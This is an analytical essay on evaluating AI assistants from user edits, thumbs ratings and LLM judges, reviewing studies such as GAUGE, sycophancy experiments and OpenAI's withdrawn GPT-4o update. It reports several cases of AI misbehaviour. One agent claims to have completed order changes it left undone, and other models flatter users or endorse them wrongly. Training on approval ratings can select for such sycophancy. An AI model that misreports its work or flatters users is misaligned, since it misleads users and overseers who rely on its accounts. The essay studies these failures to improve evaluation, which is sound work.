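*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of learning from an edit. The comparison is about training, but the assumptions behind each method matter just as much when a developer uses edits for evaluation.

A developer can treat the edited text as the corrected answer and train the model to produce it. This assumes that the user's version is close to ideal. If users usually improve a draft only part of the way, the model learns to stop there too. In the paper's analysis, the trained model can fall short of the best one by an amount that depends on

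(1 − γ) × *D*

where γ is the lowest probability that a user turns a draft into the ideal text, and *D* measures how far the original model is from the ideal one. Collecting more edits of the same kind doesn't remove this shortfall.

The edit can also serve as a preference pair, with the edited text as the better one. This requires only that users tend to improve what they edit. Formally, if the ideal model is three times as likely to write text A as text B, users must be three times as likely to change B into A as to change A into B. An edited draft can therefore be useful even if it still contains errors.

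Finally, the developer can train the model to keep the amount of editing low. This assumes that larger edits mean worse drafts, so it has all the weaknesses of edit distance. Misra and colleagues analysed this approach mathematically but didn't train a model with it, because the version they analysed is impractical to compute.

A language model again played the user in the experiments. A "strong" user applied all its preferences when editing, while a "weak" user applied only some of them each time. The table shows the average edit distance in a later test with a strong user, as a proportion of the draft's length. Lower is better, and values can exceed 1.

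| Training method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Corrected answers | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Training on corrected answers worked well for summaries when the edits were complete and hardly at all when they were partial, as the analysis predicts. Preference pairs worked better than corrected answers when edits were partial, but in one case they made the summaries worse than no training did, and the researchers had to cut off repeated text in some outputs. Combining the two methods was much better for summaries but not reliably better for emails. The results support the claim that partial edits make poor reference answers, but they don't identify a method that is best for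 every product.

They also don't test correctness. Misra and colleagues define the ideal model mainly as one whose drafts need little editing, and the simulated users edited for style. In their model of the user, an edit depends on the request, its context and the draft. When a doctor adds an X-ray result, the edit also depends on information that is in none of these, and none of the three approaches can correct for that. The edited note, used as a corrected answer, contains a fact the model couldn't have known. Treating the draft and the edited note as a preference pair rewards notes that include such results, and counting the edit as a cost penalises the draft for leaving the result out.

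### Deciding what an edit can be used for

A developer can use some edits as complete reference answers and others as single checks on later drafts, while some don't apply to the model. A single check tests for one property, such as whether the note gives the duration of the pain as three months. Unlike a reference answer, it doesn't require the rest of the user's text to be right. The following procedure sorts edits into these three groups.

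1. **Recover the input.** Find the prompt, recording and records that the model had when it wrote the draft. Without them, nobody can tell whether a factual edit exposes an error, so it yields nothing.
2. **Split the revision into atomic edits.** Use other drafts and other users to identify personal edits. These may provide checks for the person or site concerned, but not for everyone.
3. **Look for support in the input.** If the new information isn't there, record what was missing and don't count the edit against the model. If the input contradicts the edit, ask an expert, because the user may have made a mistake or may have known that the record was out of date.
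4. **Decide whether the task required the change.** If it did, write a single check for it. If the draft was acceptable either way, the edit yields nothing.
5. **Consider the whole text as a reference answer only after an expert has reviewed it.** Undo the unsupported edits first. The expert then has to check the sentences the user left alone as well as the ones they changed, because users miss errors.

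The knee note would provide checks for the three-month duration and the missing "probably". It might also provide checks for the dose and the history of ulcers, if experts agree that such a note should include them. Deleting the mention of the cold and abbreviating "right" provide no checks. The X-ray result shows only that the scribe lacked access to the chart.

Once an expert had removed the X-ray sentence and approved the rest, the note could serve as a reference answer. It would still be only one of many good notes, so a new draft shouldn't lose marks for writing "right knee" in full. Reference answers are safer where correct answers vary little, such as in a form with fields for the drug, dose and frequency.

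How the developer can use the edit to the kettle email depends on why the employee changed the date. If the order record already gave 19 June, the developer can use the edit to test whether the assistant reports the date in the record. If the employee had just spoken to the warehouse, the edit can't be used to test the model, though the shop might want to give the assistant access to the warehouse's updates. If the employee always adds a week to be safe, the developer could build that into this employee's drafts, but would be wrong to expect it in anyone else's.

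## Where user approval and correctness come apart

The shop employee could correct the kettle's delivery date because they knew the right one, but the customer didn't know it. If the employee had sent the draft unchanged, the customer would have received a prompt, polite reply with a clear but wrong date, and might well have sincerely given it five stars.

Mistakes like this would remain even if every customer gave a rating, so self-selection doesn't explain them. Users may approve of a bad response because they can't check it, because it matches their opinions, or because they rate it before its consequences appear. They may also dislike a good response because it refuses a request or contains bad news.

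### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) at Amazon measured how often satisfying conversations end in a failed task. AI agents handled retail and airline requests from τ²-bench, a public test of customer-service agents, while a language model played the customers. The requests involve changes to a simulated database, so software can check whether the agent made the right changes. Three people who didn't know the outcomes then read 150 of the conversations and rated each from 1 to 7.

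The panel gave 40 of the 150 conversations a rating of at least 5, which counts as satisfied. The agent had failed the task in 23 of those 40 (57.5%). This figure is informative only when compared with the base rate, the share of all 150 conversations in which the agent failed. The table is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Panel's rating | Task completed | Task failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
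| Satisfied | 17 | 23 | 57.5% |
| Not satisfied | 47 | 63 | 57.3% |
| All conversations | 64 | 86 | 57.3% |

Of the 40 conversations that the panel liked, 57.5% had failed, the same rate as among all the conversations, so a developer could not have used satisfaction to pick out the successful ones. Satisfaction would have been a useful sign of success if 90% of all the conversations had failed, and a warning of failure if only 20% had.

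The paper also compares the 57.5% failure rate with a ceiling of 20%, the most that the researchers think a sound release test should let through. The rate for satisfying conversations is far above that ceiling, but so would be the rate for almost any random selection from a sample in which most tasks failed. The evidence that satisfaction carried no information comes from the comparison with the base rate. Forty conversations are too few to rule out a modest positive link between satisfaction and success, but across all 150 the correlation between rating and success was slightly negative (−0.147), so there is little sign of one. Because the researchers chose the sample to include many failures, 57.5% doesn't estimate how often a real company fails its satisfied customers.

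In one retail conversation, a customer wanted to change all their pending T-shirt orders to a small purple V-neck. The agent reported that it had completed both modifications, and the customer ended the chat satisfied. The panel rated the chat 5.5 out of 7. The agent had made 12 of the 13 necessary tool calls (instructions to the shop's software) correctly but left one pending order unchanged, which the customer could not have known from the conversation.

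The panel's ratings of respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would return were also poor guides to whether the agent had succeeded. Between 56% and 64% of the conversations rated highly on these had failed. The raters agreed closely with one another, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. They consistently judged how pleasant the conversations were rather than whether the agent had changed the orders.

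Bodhwani and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics tutoring, where 12 of the 31 conversations rated 8 or more out of 10 (38.7%) ended in a wrong answer. In one conversation rated 10 out of 10, the problem concerned 11 players who each pass to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that one player makes 30 passes, which gives 330 in total, but then congratulated the student on reaching 165.

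The tutoring result is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't give the error rate across all conversations. It mentions 50 graded conversations, 31 of them highly rated, and 38.7% of those 31 ended with a wrong answer. The overall error rate was therefore between 24%, if the other 19 all ended correctly, and 62%, if they all ended wrongly. At 24%, highly rated conversations were more likely than average to end wrongly, and at 62% they were much less likely to. The result shows that people can give high ratings to wrong answers, but not that their ratings were useless for finding right ones.

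### What the panel could and couldn't see

The three raters read conversations between an agent and a simulated shopper, and had no order of their own at stake. The researchers told them to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and warned them that an agent can seem great without solving the problem. Some of the gap between satisfaction and success therefore comes from these instructions. A real customer might care more about the outcome, and would find out later if the wrong shirt arrived. The experiment is good evidence that an observer can infer little about success from how pleasant a conversation is, but weaker evidence about thumbs ratings from users who have something at stake.

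The raters noticed visible breakdowns. The paper gives their average rating for each of 12 versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, four of which the researchers had deliberately impaired. Three of the impaired versions had very short output limits, and they received the three lowest ratings. The fourth had to stop after six steps and never completed a task, yet its average rating was 4.64, compared with 4.15 for the standard version, which completed 67% of its tasks. Each average comes from only about a dozen conversations, but the pattern is plausible, because raters can easily see that a reply is garbled but may not notice that a polite conversation has ended too early.

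Bodhwani and colleagues also tested LLM judges on about 3,700 conversations with 25 agents, built from 14 models by six companies. One judge played an operations supervisor and could see the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls. The failure rate among the conversations it accepted was 20.0%, about half the 40.2% rate across all conversations. The other judge played an ordinary shopper and saw only the visible conversation. The failure rate among the conversations that satisfied it was 32.7%. Given one successful conversation and one failure, the supervisor would score the success higher about 73% of the time and the shopper 49% of the time, which is no better than chance.

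The researchers conclude that an evaluator's access to evidence matters more than its ability. This is plausible, but the two judges also had different instructions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of seeing the tool calls from that of being told to care about the result. Even with the extra evidence, the supervisor mistakenly gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7.

Even the better judge was unreliable for close decisions. Its ranking of the 25 agents had a correlation of 0.94 with their ranking by completed tasks. It preferred the worse agent in under 1% of pairs when the success rates differed by at least ten percentage points, but in 27 of 87 pairs (31%) when the difference was smaller. Some of those 27 may not be mistakes, because each success rate has a standard error of several points and the true order of two similar agents is uncertain. But a developer choosing between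 two good versions usually faces a difference this small, and couldn't rely on the judge alone.

Two attempts to repair the judges' scores failed. The first adjusted the scores for six types of customer, such as impatient or anxious ones, to match the human ratings more closely. This raised the correlation with task success from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used for the adjustment, but for a type of customer not included in that data, the correlation fell to 0.68. The second averaged the scores of four judges, but this produced the same 27 errors on close pairs because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Refusing to rank agents with nearly equal scores cut the error rate to about 15%, but left more than half of the close pairs undecided.

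### Approval of agreement

Users can misjudge a response because they lack information, as when a customer can't see the database. Someone asking for advice about a quarrel has plenty of information but also has a strong interest in one answer. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them more than it should. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

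The researchers then compared reactions to approving and disapproving replies in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated its responses about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been right (by about one point on a seven-point scale) and less willing to apologise or try to repair the relationship (by about half a point).

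To test whether warmth explained the higher ratings, the researchers ran another experiment in which they separately varied whether replies sounded friendly and human or neutral and machine-like. Quality ratings differed significantly with approval of the user's behaviour but not with tone.

It is harder to show that the high ratings were mistaken, because the 800 people gave the chatbot only their own side of a real conflict, and some of them may have been right. The experiments built on Reddit posts partly avoid this problem, because other people had already judged the writer to be in the wrong, but participants there only imagined themselves in the writer's place. The study also had no neutral reply, because the researchers found that people often took neutral answers as approval. Without one, the results can't show whether users reward agreement or punish criticism. Either way, the ratings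 a developer sees are biased against the version that tells users they were wrong.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, looked for the same bias in discussions of public policy. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, ranging from one instructed to put accuracy before agreement to one instructed always to support the user. On a test in which a simulated user kept challenging the model's answers, the accuracy-first version ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary model for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust.

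Those 200 people did not take part in the accuracy test, and the question of whether a four-day week is a good idea has no correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer false statements. The instructions also changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed. Still, a developer choosing among these versions by satisfaction would have rejected the one that best resisted pressure to give wrong answers. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher on satisfaction than the ordinary model. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small difference. There may also have been little approval left to gain, because the ordinary model already agreed with users a great deal.

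Ratings from ordinary use show a similar tendency. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations that a classifier had flagged as potentially disempowering users, for example by distorting their beliefs or leading them to act against their values. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. The researchers couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a more careful response, and the ratings applied to whole conversations, so users may have liked something other than the potentially disempowering parts. Even so, a thumbs-up evidently didn't mean that a conversation had no such parts.

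### Refusals and bad news

If a customer asks a shop's chatbot for a refund a month after the return period has closed, the correct answer will disappoint them. A thumbs-down accurately records their disappointment, but a developer who counts it as an error will favour a version of the chatbot that promises refunds the shop won't pay.

User approval can also diverge from correctness when a chatbot refuses a request on safety grounds. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports an experiment in which people judged different ways of responding to requests that a chatbot might have to decline. They reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to partial compliance, in which the chatbot helps with some of the request. The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in whether people considered it ethically appropriate, while the user's intentions explained almost none. These ratings therefore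 mostly show how people prefer a chatbot to respond, rather than when it should refuse.

What users do next can also reflect a dislike of refusals. A model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared what users did next in the two cases to estimate the effect of the refusal itself, much as a randomised trial would. The study covered 15 models in the LMSYS and WildChat chat logs. For about half of the models with precise enough estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to carry on. The others showed no clear effect. For one of them, refusals seemed to increase engagement, but only because persistent users kept trying the same request.

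These estimates include both correct and overcautious refusals, so they measure how much refusing lowers user approval but not whether the model was right to refuse. To determine that, the developer has to compare the request with the policy the model was meant to follow.

### Help that feels like work

Users can also give an assistant low ratings when it improves their work, if using it takes effort. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues at Microsoft Research asked 297 people to write two professional briefs with an AI assistant. About half, chosen at random, wrote the first brief using an assistant with extra planning panels. Before it produced a draft, they had to set out their message, reader and purpose, then choose an approach and a structure. The others used an ordinary chat window beside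 an editable document, and everyone used this ordinary version for the second brief.

An LLM judge scored the briefs from 1 to 4 on each of seven qualities, such as the strength of the argument and the feasibility of the proposal. The researchers removed all formatting before scoring because an early trial had shown that headings influenced the judge's scores. The writers with planning panels scored 0.089 points higher on average, a small effect (0.29 standard deviations). They kept most of this advantage in the second brief, which they wrote without the panels (0.21 standard deviations). Human raters, who read 107 of the briefs with their formatting, found a larger difference of about 0.44 points in each task.

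Yet the writers with the panels rated the assistant 0.34 points lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and 0.25 points lower for the control it gave them. They also reported a higher workload, averaging 4.71 out of 10 compared with 3.96. If Microsoft had chosen the assistant with the higher helpfulness rating, it would have picked the one that led to worse briefs.

The writers' ratings were reasonable, however. They spent an average of 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 in the other group, and someone with a deadline may not think a slightly better brief is worth another 12 minutes. Each writer had also used only one assistant, so they could not know how their brief would have turned out with the other. Their ratings may accurately describe what using the panels was like, but they are a poor measure of the quality of the briefs.

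The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. The LLM judge agreed only moderately with the human raters, who could see the extra headings in the briefs written with the panels. The researchers also did not preregister their analysis. A later recall test also suggested a benefit. After three days, 65% of the returning writers who had used the panels could recall the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others, though only 159 people came back. Kewenig and colleagues compare the result with earlier findings that students learn more from demanding classes but feel that they learn less.

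### Ratings given too early

People often rate advice about a purchase before the product arrives, when they can't yet check whether the advice was right. *RLHS* (2025) compares two versions of a shopping chatbot, both based on a small Llama model. One was trained on feedback given straight after the conversation, and the other on feedback that took some of the simulated consequences into account. Human buyers rated the chatbot, learned more about what they had bought, then rated the chatbot again and decided whether to keep the item.

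Right after the conversation, buyers were slightly happier with the version trained on immediate feedback, but once they knew the outcome, they clearly preferred the other version. A developer who collected only the first rating would have chosen the wrong version, even if every buyer answered honestly. The second rating was still an opinion, but a better informed one, so in such cases developers may be able to fix the problem by asking the same users later instead of asking someone else.

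### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks both to help train a ChatGPT update that it later withdrew and to help decide whether to release it. In training, OpenAI added a reward based on these clicks to the signals it already used to score the model's responses. It also changed memory and the freshness of the model's data, and each of these changes had looked beneficial by itself.

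OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for predicted approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If quality has a weight of 80% and approval 20%, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 5.8. If the two have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 7.0 to 6.5, even though quality is scored the same way as before.

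Before release, the offline evaluations generally looked good, as did the A/B test, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results. It relied on the results and completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it saw that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day.

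The episode is suggestive but not conclusive evidence about training on ratings. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and "likely" amplified the shift, but it changed several things at once and has not published a comparison without the thumbs reward. The mechanism is credible, and Meta had a related problem when it trained a chatbot on heart reactions. Training is a particularly hard test of a rating because it searches for whatever responses score well. Even if approval and quality go together in most ordinary responses, training will find the poor responses that users approve of.

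Whatever caused the flattery, users in the A/B test preferred a model that OpenAI had to withdraw within days. A model that had never been trained on ratings could have passed the same test by flattering people. The test was also a poor check on the training, because both partly relied on thumbs ratings and any bias towards agreement would have skewed both in the same direction. A developer who trains on ratings needs at least one release test that doesn't use them.

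Some of the danger remains even if a team keeps ratings out of training. If the team tries twenty versions of its instructions to the model and keeps the one with the most thumbs-up, it is still selecting for whatever pleases users, only more slowly. Bodhwani and colleagues warn against using satisfaction alone for this reason.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with advice that users later regret, but not with errors they never discover. In a fuller account published a few days later, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to be willing to stop a release because of testers' concerns, even when the A/B results look good.

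### Where users know best

In the same account, OpenAI still called the thumbs signal often useful, because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". It gives no figures, and the user may be objecting to a refusal or an unwelcome fact. But the claim is plausible, and none of the experiments above contradicts it. They mostly show people approving of responses that were wrong, harmful or too agreeable, which is a reason to distrust a thumbs-up. A user who complains has usually noticed something, and a developer can read the response to find out what. When a user misses a fault and gives a thumbs-up, the rating gives the developer no reason to look for it.

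For some tasks, the user's opinion is the best evidence available. Only the user can say whether a birthday poem sounds like something they would send, whether a summary is short enough for them, or whether a film suggestion appeals. Bodhwani and colleagues accept that satisfaction is a valid measure of a customer's experience, and recommend measuring it alongside task success. A company can complete every order and still leave its customers feeling insulted, and a database check would not reveal that problem.

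Users can judge correctness well when they can test the answer or already know it. A programmer who runs a suggested command sees whether it works, and an employee can tell whether a draft gives their own job title correctly. But users may be able to judge only part of what matters. The programmer may not notice that the command has also left a password exposed, and a student who found an explanation clear still cannot say whether they could solve the next problem.

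A user who can't judge an answer when it arrives may be able to judge it well later. When the email arrives, the customer waiting for the kettle can't tell whether the delivery date is correct. If the shop asked a day after the promised date, the customer would know better than anyone at the shop whether it was.

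## User feedback and LLM judges compared

A developer who has to choose between two versions of the assistant today can't wait until the kettle arrives to learn whether the delivery date was right. An LLM judge can score both versions' drafts within minutes. If the judge has only the customer's question and the draft, it can check whether the draft is polite and answers the question, but not whether 12 June is the right date. If it also has the order record, it can check the date, but it can't account for a delay that the warehouse reported to the employee by phone, because the call left no record.

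The employee knows about the call and what the email is meant to achieve. But they may not have checked the order record, and they see only their own drafts. When a user and a judge disagree, they may have different evidence, so a developer shouldn't decide in advance which to trust.

### Coverage, cost, consistency and bias

| | User feedback | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The user's intention and private context, sometimes the outcome | The conversation, the scoring instructions and any records the developer supplies |
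| Coverage | The minority of responses that users react to | Any response the developer chooses |
| Cost | Free to collect, but slow to interpret | Roughly 0.1 to 1.5 US cents per comparison |
| Consistency | Varies with the user and the design of the product | High when the same judge repeats a task, lower when the model or prompt changes |
| Known biases | Self-selection, liking agreement, disliking refusals | Liking formatting, confident wording, padding, one position or its own answers |

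*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five LLM judges on pairs of answers that people had already compared. With safeguards against bias, Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about 0.1 cents per comparison and Claude Sonnet 4 about 1.5 cents. Gemini agreed with people in 71.0% of 400 cases and Claude in 69.5%, so paying more did not measurably improve agreement.

Asking an LLM judge the same question again is a poor test of whether its verdict is right. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports about 541,000 judgements from 21 models. Two of the models gave nearly the same verdicts each time but strongly favoured answers in one position. The worse of the two, Qwen 3 8B, was 19 percentage points away from choosing both positions equally often, compared with 0.2 points for the best model in the study.

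Raw agreement with people can also overstate how well a judge performs. On MT-Bench, a public set of chatbot answers that people have compared in pairs, raw agreement was about 85%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.48. Chance can't explain all of that difference, because 85% agreement on two equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.70. Norman and colleagues calculated raw agreement without the pairs that people considered tied. If the kappa includes those pairs, much of the drop probably comes from judges picking a winner where people saw none.

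Studies disagree about some biases because they test them differently. Soumik found almost no position bias, even in Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two strongly biased models in the larger study. But Soumik tested pairs of identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie. Norman and colleagues found hardly any link between length and verdict in ordinary answers, but three of Soumik's five judges preferred answers padded to nearly three times their original length. Judges may therefore reward padding even if they ignore ordinary differences in length.

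Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's study. Across 30 pairs of answers with the same content, four of the five judges chose the version with headings and bullet points over plain prose 73% to 97% of the time. Two people who compared the same pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average. Judges of images and text also tended to score their own answers higher than other models', according to *MM-JudgeBias* (2026).

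Confident wording, flattery and wordiness can also change a judge's verdict. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took answers that a judge had rejected and rewrote them in one of these styles. The judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when it compared two answers side by side, but its preference changed in only 9% when it scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. The lower figure may partly reflect the coarser measurement, since a judge that gives most answers the same score has few preferences to change.

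Judges do much better when they have the right answer to compare with. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten recent models difficult questions, an AI system's answers and the correct answers. On average, the judges marked 96.5% of the answers correctly. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the judges' own near-unanimous verdicts were treated as the correct marks for 553 of the 600 questions. The prompt barely affected accuracy, but it changed the kind of mistake the judges made. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81.3% of their errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one.

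### Hiding and showing the user's complaint

In July 2025, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* tested whether a user's complaint helps a model write a better answer. An automatic detector picked out 1,000 apparent complaints from LMSYS and 1,000 from WildChat. GPT-4o-mini then wrote two new answers for each. It wrote one from scratch, with only the user's message before the original answer. For the other, the informed answer, it also had the original answer and the complaint.

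A reward model scored the answers, once with the complaint hidden and once with it included in the user's request. The table shows how often the answer named first scored higher.

| Comparison | LMSYS, hidden | LMSYS, shown | WildChat, hidden | WildChat, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed answer against answer from scratch | 19% | 48% | 9% | 44% |
| Informed answer against original answer | 61% | 89% | 46% | 84% |
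| Answer from scratch against original answer | 86% | 81% | 90% | 89% |

The informed answers were rated much higher when the scorer was shown the complaint, although their text hadn't changed. In the vegan pasta example, a scorer that has only the original request may treat the informed answer as oddly restrictive. That isn't necessarily wrong, because most people who ask for a pasta recipe may prefer the ordinary one. The score is closer to what a typical person who sent the original message would want when the complaint is hidden, and closer to what this user wanted when it is shown.

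Even with the complaint shown, the informed answers won only about half of their comparisons with answers written from scratch. One possible reason is that complaints contain little useful information. Another is that GPT-4o-mini may have kept some faults from the original answer, which it was given only when it wrote the informed version. Most of the original answers in LMSYS came from a weaker model.

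By one of the paper's counts, only about 30% of the messages the detector labelled as complaints in whole conversations were complaints. If a mislabelled message was actually a new request, adding it to the prompt could easily have made the rewritten answer worse.

### Corrupted answers and real complaints

Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran a more controlled test in September 2026. They started with 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash then made four damaged versions of each answer, 2,000 in total. One swapped a cause with its effect, one removed an essential detail, one replaced a name or number with a wrong one, and one reversed a logical condition. For example, a database command meant to delete inactive users might lose its condition and delete every user. People checked 64 of the damaged answers and judged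 92.2% of them invalid.

For each fault, Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short, casual correction like one a user might send. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised every faulty answer, once with that message and once without it. Unlike GPT-4o-mini in the earlier experiment, both models had the faulty answer each time, so only the feedback differed. The researchers repeated the procedure with 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs.

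A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the feedback and decided whether each revision had fixed the fault. Separately, it compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback and chose the better one. The last column of the table covers only the cases in which the revision made with feedback had apparently fixed the fault and the other had not, so the model should always have chosen the revision made with feedback in that comparison.

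| Material | Revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the only fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted answers | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% of 205 |
| Corrupted answers | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.8% of 574 |
| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% of 215 |
| Real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% of 274 |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many corrupted answers Qwen3-8B fixed. The percentages above come from its text, but its tables give 49.2% without feedback and 80.8% with it. Feedback helped a great deal by either count. Even telling Qwen3-8B only that the answer was wrong raised its rate from 49.2% to 59.5%, according to the tables.

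Across all the corrupted answers that Gemini 3 Flash revised, the judge preferred the revision made without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one made with feedback in 27.2%, and rated the rest as ties. A developer relying on that comparison would have concluded that feedback made the revisions worse. Some of the verdicts may have been reasonable, because both revisions often fixed the fault and the one without feedback may have been better in other ways. That explanation doesn't justify the judge's choices in the last column if the labels there are correct.

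### Are judges blind to what users know?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that user feedback may contain information that the models lack. Their results with corrupted answers point to a simpler problem, because the faults didn't depend on private knowledge. Gemini 3 Flash could repair 86.3% of them without help. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the corrupted answers with the originals, it chose the original 96.6% to 99.4% of the time, depending on the type of fault. It could recognise a missing condition in a database command when little else differed between the two answers.

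The revised answers differed in much more than whether the fault was fixed. Revisions made without feedback had a higher proportion of changes to tone and formatting, while those made with feedback more often changed the content. The judge may therefore have overlooked a small, serious fault in an answer that was otherwise more polished. In a further test, Gemini 3 Flash revised the still-faulty answers a second time, again without feedback. The judge then chose the one answer with the fault fixed in only 34.2% of 123 cases. This fits the evidence that formatting and confident wording sway judges. Scoring each answer separately might reduce the problem.

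Difficulty also affects how well LLM judges perform. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it chose the fixed answer in 87.7% of cases where it could have repaired the fault by itself, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback. A model that can't find a fault while revising is more likely to miss it while judging. Switching to a newer judge might help, but it doesn't always. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) found no consistent improvement when they replaced the older judges in three software-engineering studies with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

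The results for real complaints are much less certain. Gemini 3.1 Pro decided whether each revision had fixed the fault, and when people checked a sample of its decisions, their agreement with it had a kappa of only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for corrupted answers. If 40% of the 215 real cases in the table were mislabelled, and the judge correctly chose the other answer in all of them, its apparent successes would all come from the remaining 60%. It would then have been right in 57% of those correctly labelled cases, compared with the 34% measured across all 215.

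Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that addressing real feedback doesn't guarantee a better answer. If a user wrongly insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a revision that agrees has addressed the complaint, and a judge that prefers Canberra would count as mistaken. The researchers also found that comparing the long, specialised answers was too hard for their human annotators, so it isn't clear that people would have done better than the judge.

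This experiment would not have been a good test of private knowledge even with reliable labels, because the researchers had first used a model to remove complaints that applied to only one user, such as the request for vegan pasta. The remaining complaints were mostly about faults that anyone might notice. The experiment with hidden and shown complaints gives more direct evidence, because the same scorer judged the same answers differently once it had the user's message.

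### Similar results, different conclusions

Both research groups found that automatic scorers often rate answers higher when they were written without the user's feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* concludes that feedback is noisy and that using its content doesn't always help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the feedback was useful and that the scorer's ratings didn't reflect the improvement.

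The July 2025 results partly support both conclusions. Showing the scorer the complaint raised the informed answers' share of wins on LMSYS from 19% to 48%, so missing information explains much of their poor showing. But if that had been the only problem, the informed answers should have won most of the comparisons, and they still won slightly less than half. A stronger model can sometimes produce a better answer by starting again than by repairing a weak one in response to a vague complaint.

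The New York researchers also trained two small models on the new answers. On MT-Bench, the models trained on informed answers mostly scored higher than those trained on answers written from scratch to the same questions. On WildBench, which has longer and more difficult questions, they always scored lower. The largest gap was 31.8 against 51.7. The researchers suggest that WildBench's instructions are already clear, and that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow them less closely. The benchmark's questions have no hidden complaint that could explain the gap, but GPT-4 scored the results, so a bias towards some style of answer could have contributed.

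Neither group ran the comparison that would best separate the two explanations. In it, the judge would compare the same two revisions with the feedback hidden and then shown. The faults would be ones that people had verified, and human judgments would serve as a benchmark. If the judge chose the fixed answers only when it had the feedback, its main problem would be missing information. If it still chose the more polished answers with the feedback shown, the developer would need a different judge or a different way of scoring.

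### Predicting what a researcher wants

Personalised products are harder for LLM judges to evaluate, because a good response for one person may be a poor one for another. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) describes MyScholarQA, a system that searches scientific papers and writes a report tailored to a particular researcher. Before writing, it infers a profile of the researcher from papers they choose and suggests ways to adapt the report.

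The system did well on an offline test set with simulated users and 16 automatic measures. The team had checked its new LLM-based measures against human labels, and agreement on the yes-or-no measures was between 82% and 97%. But when 21 computer scientists used the system in 90-minute interviews, they were dissatisfied with 27% of its profile statements, suggestions and tailored content. Balepur and colleagues found nine common faults that none of the automatic measures covered. Some profiles took something true of one paper and applied it to all the person's work. Of the suggestions users rejected, 43.8% would have narrowed the report too much. The LLM judges had been fairly reliable on the developers' criteria, but those criteria left out much of what users cared about.

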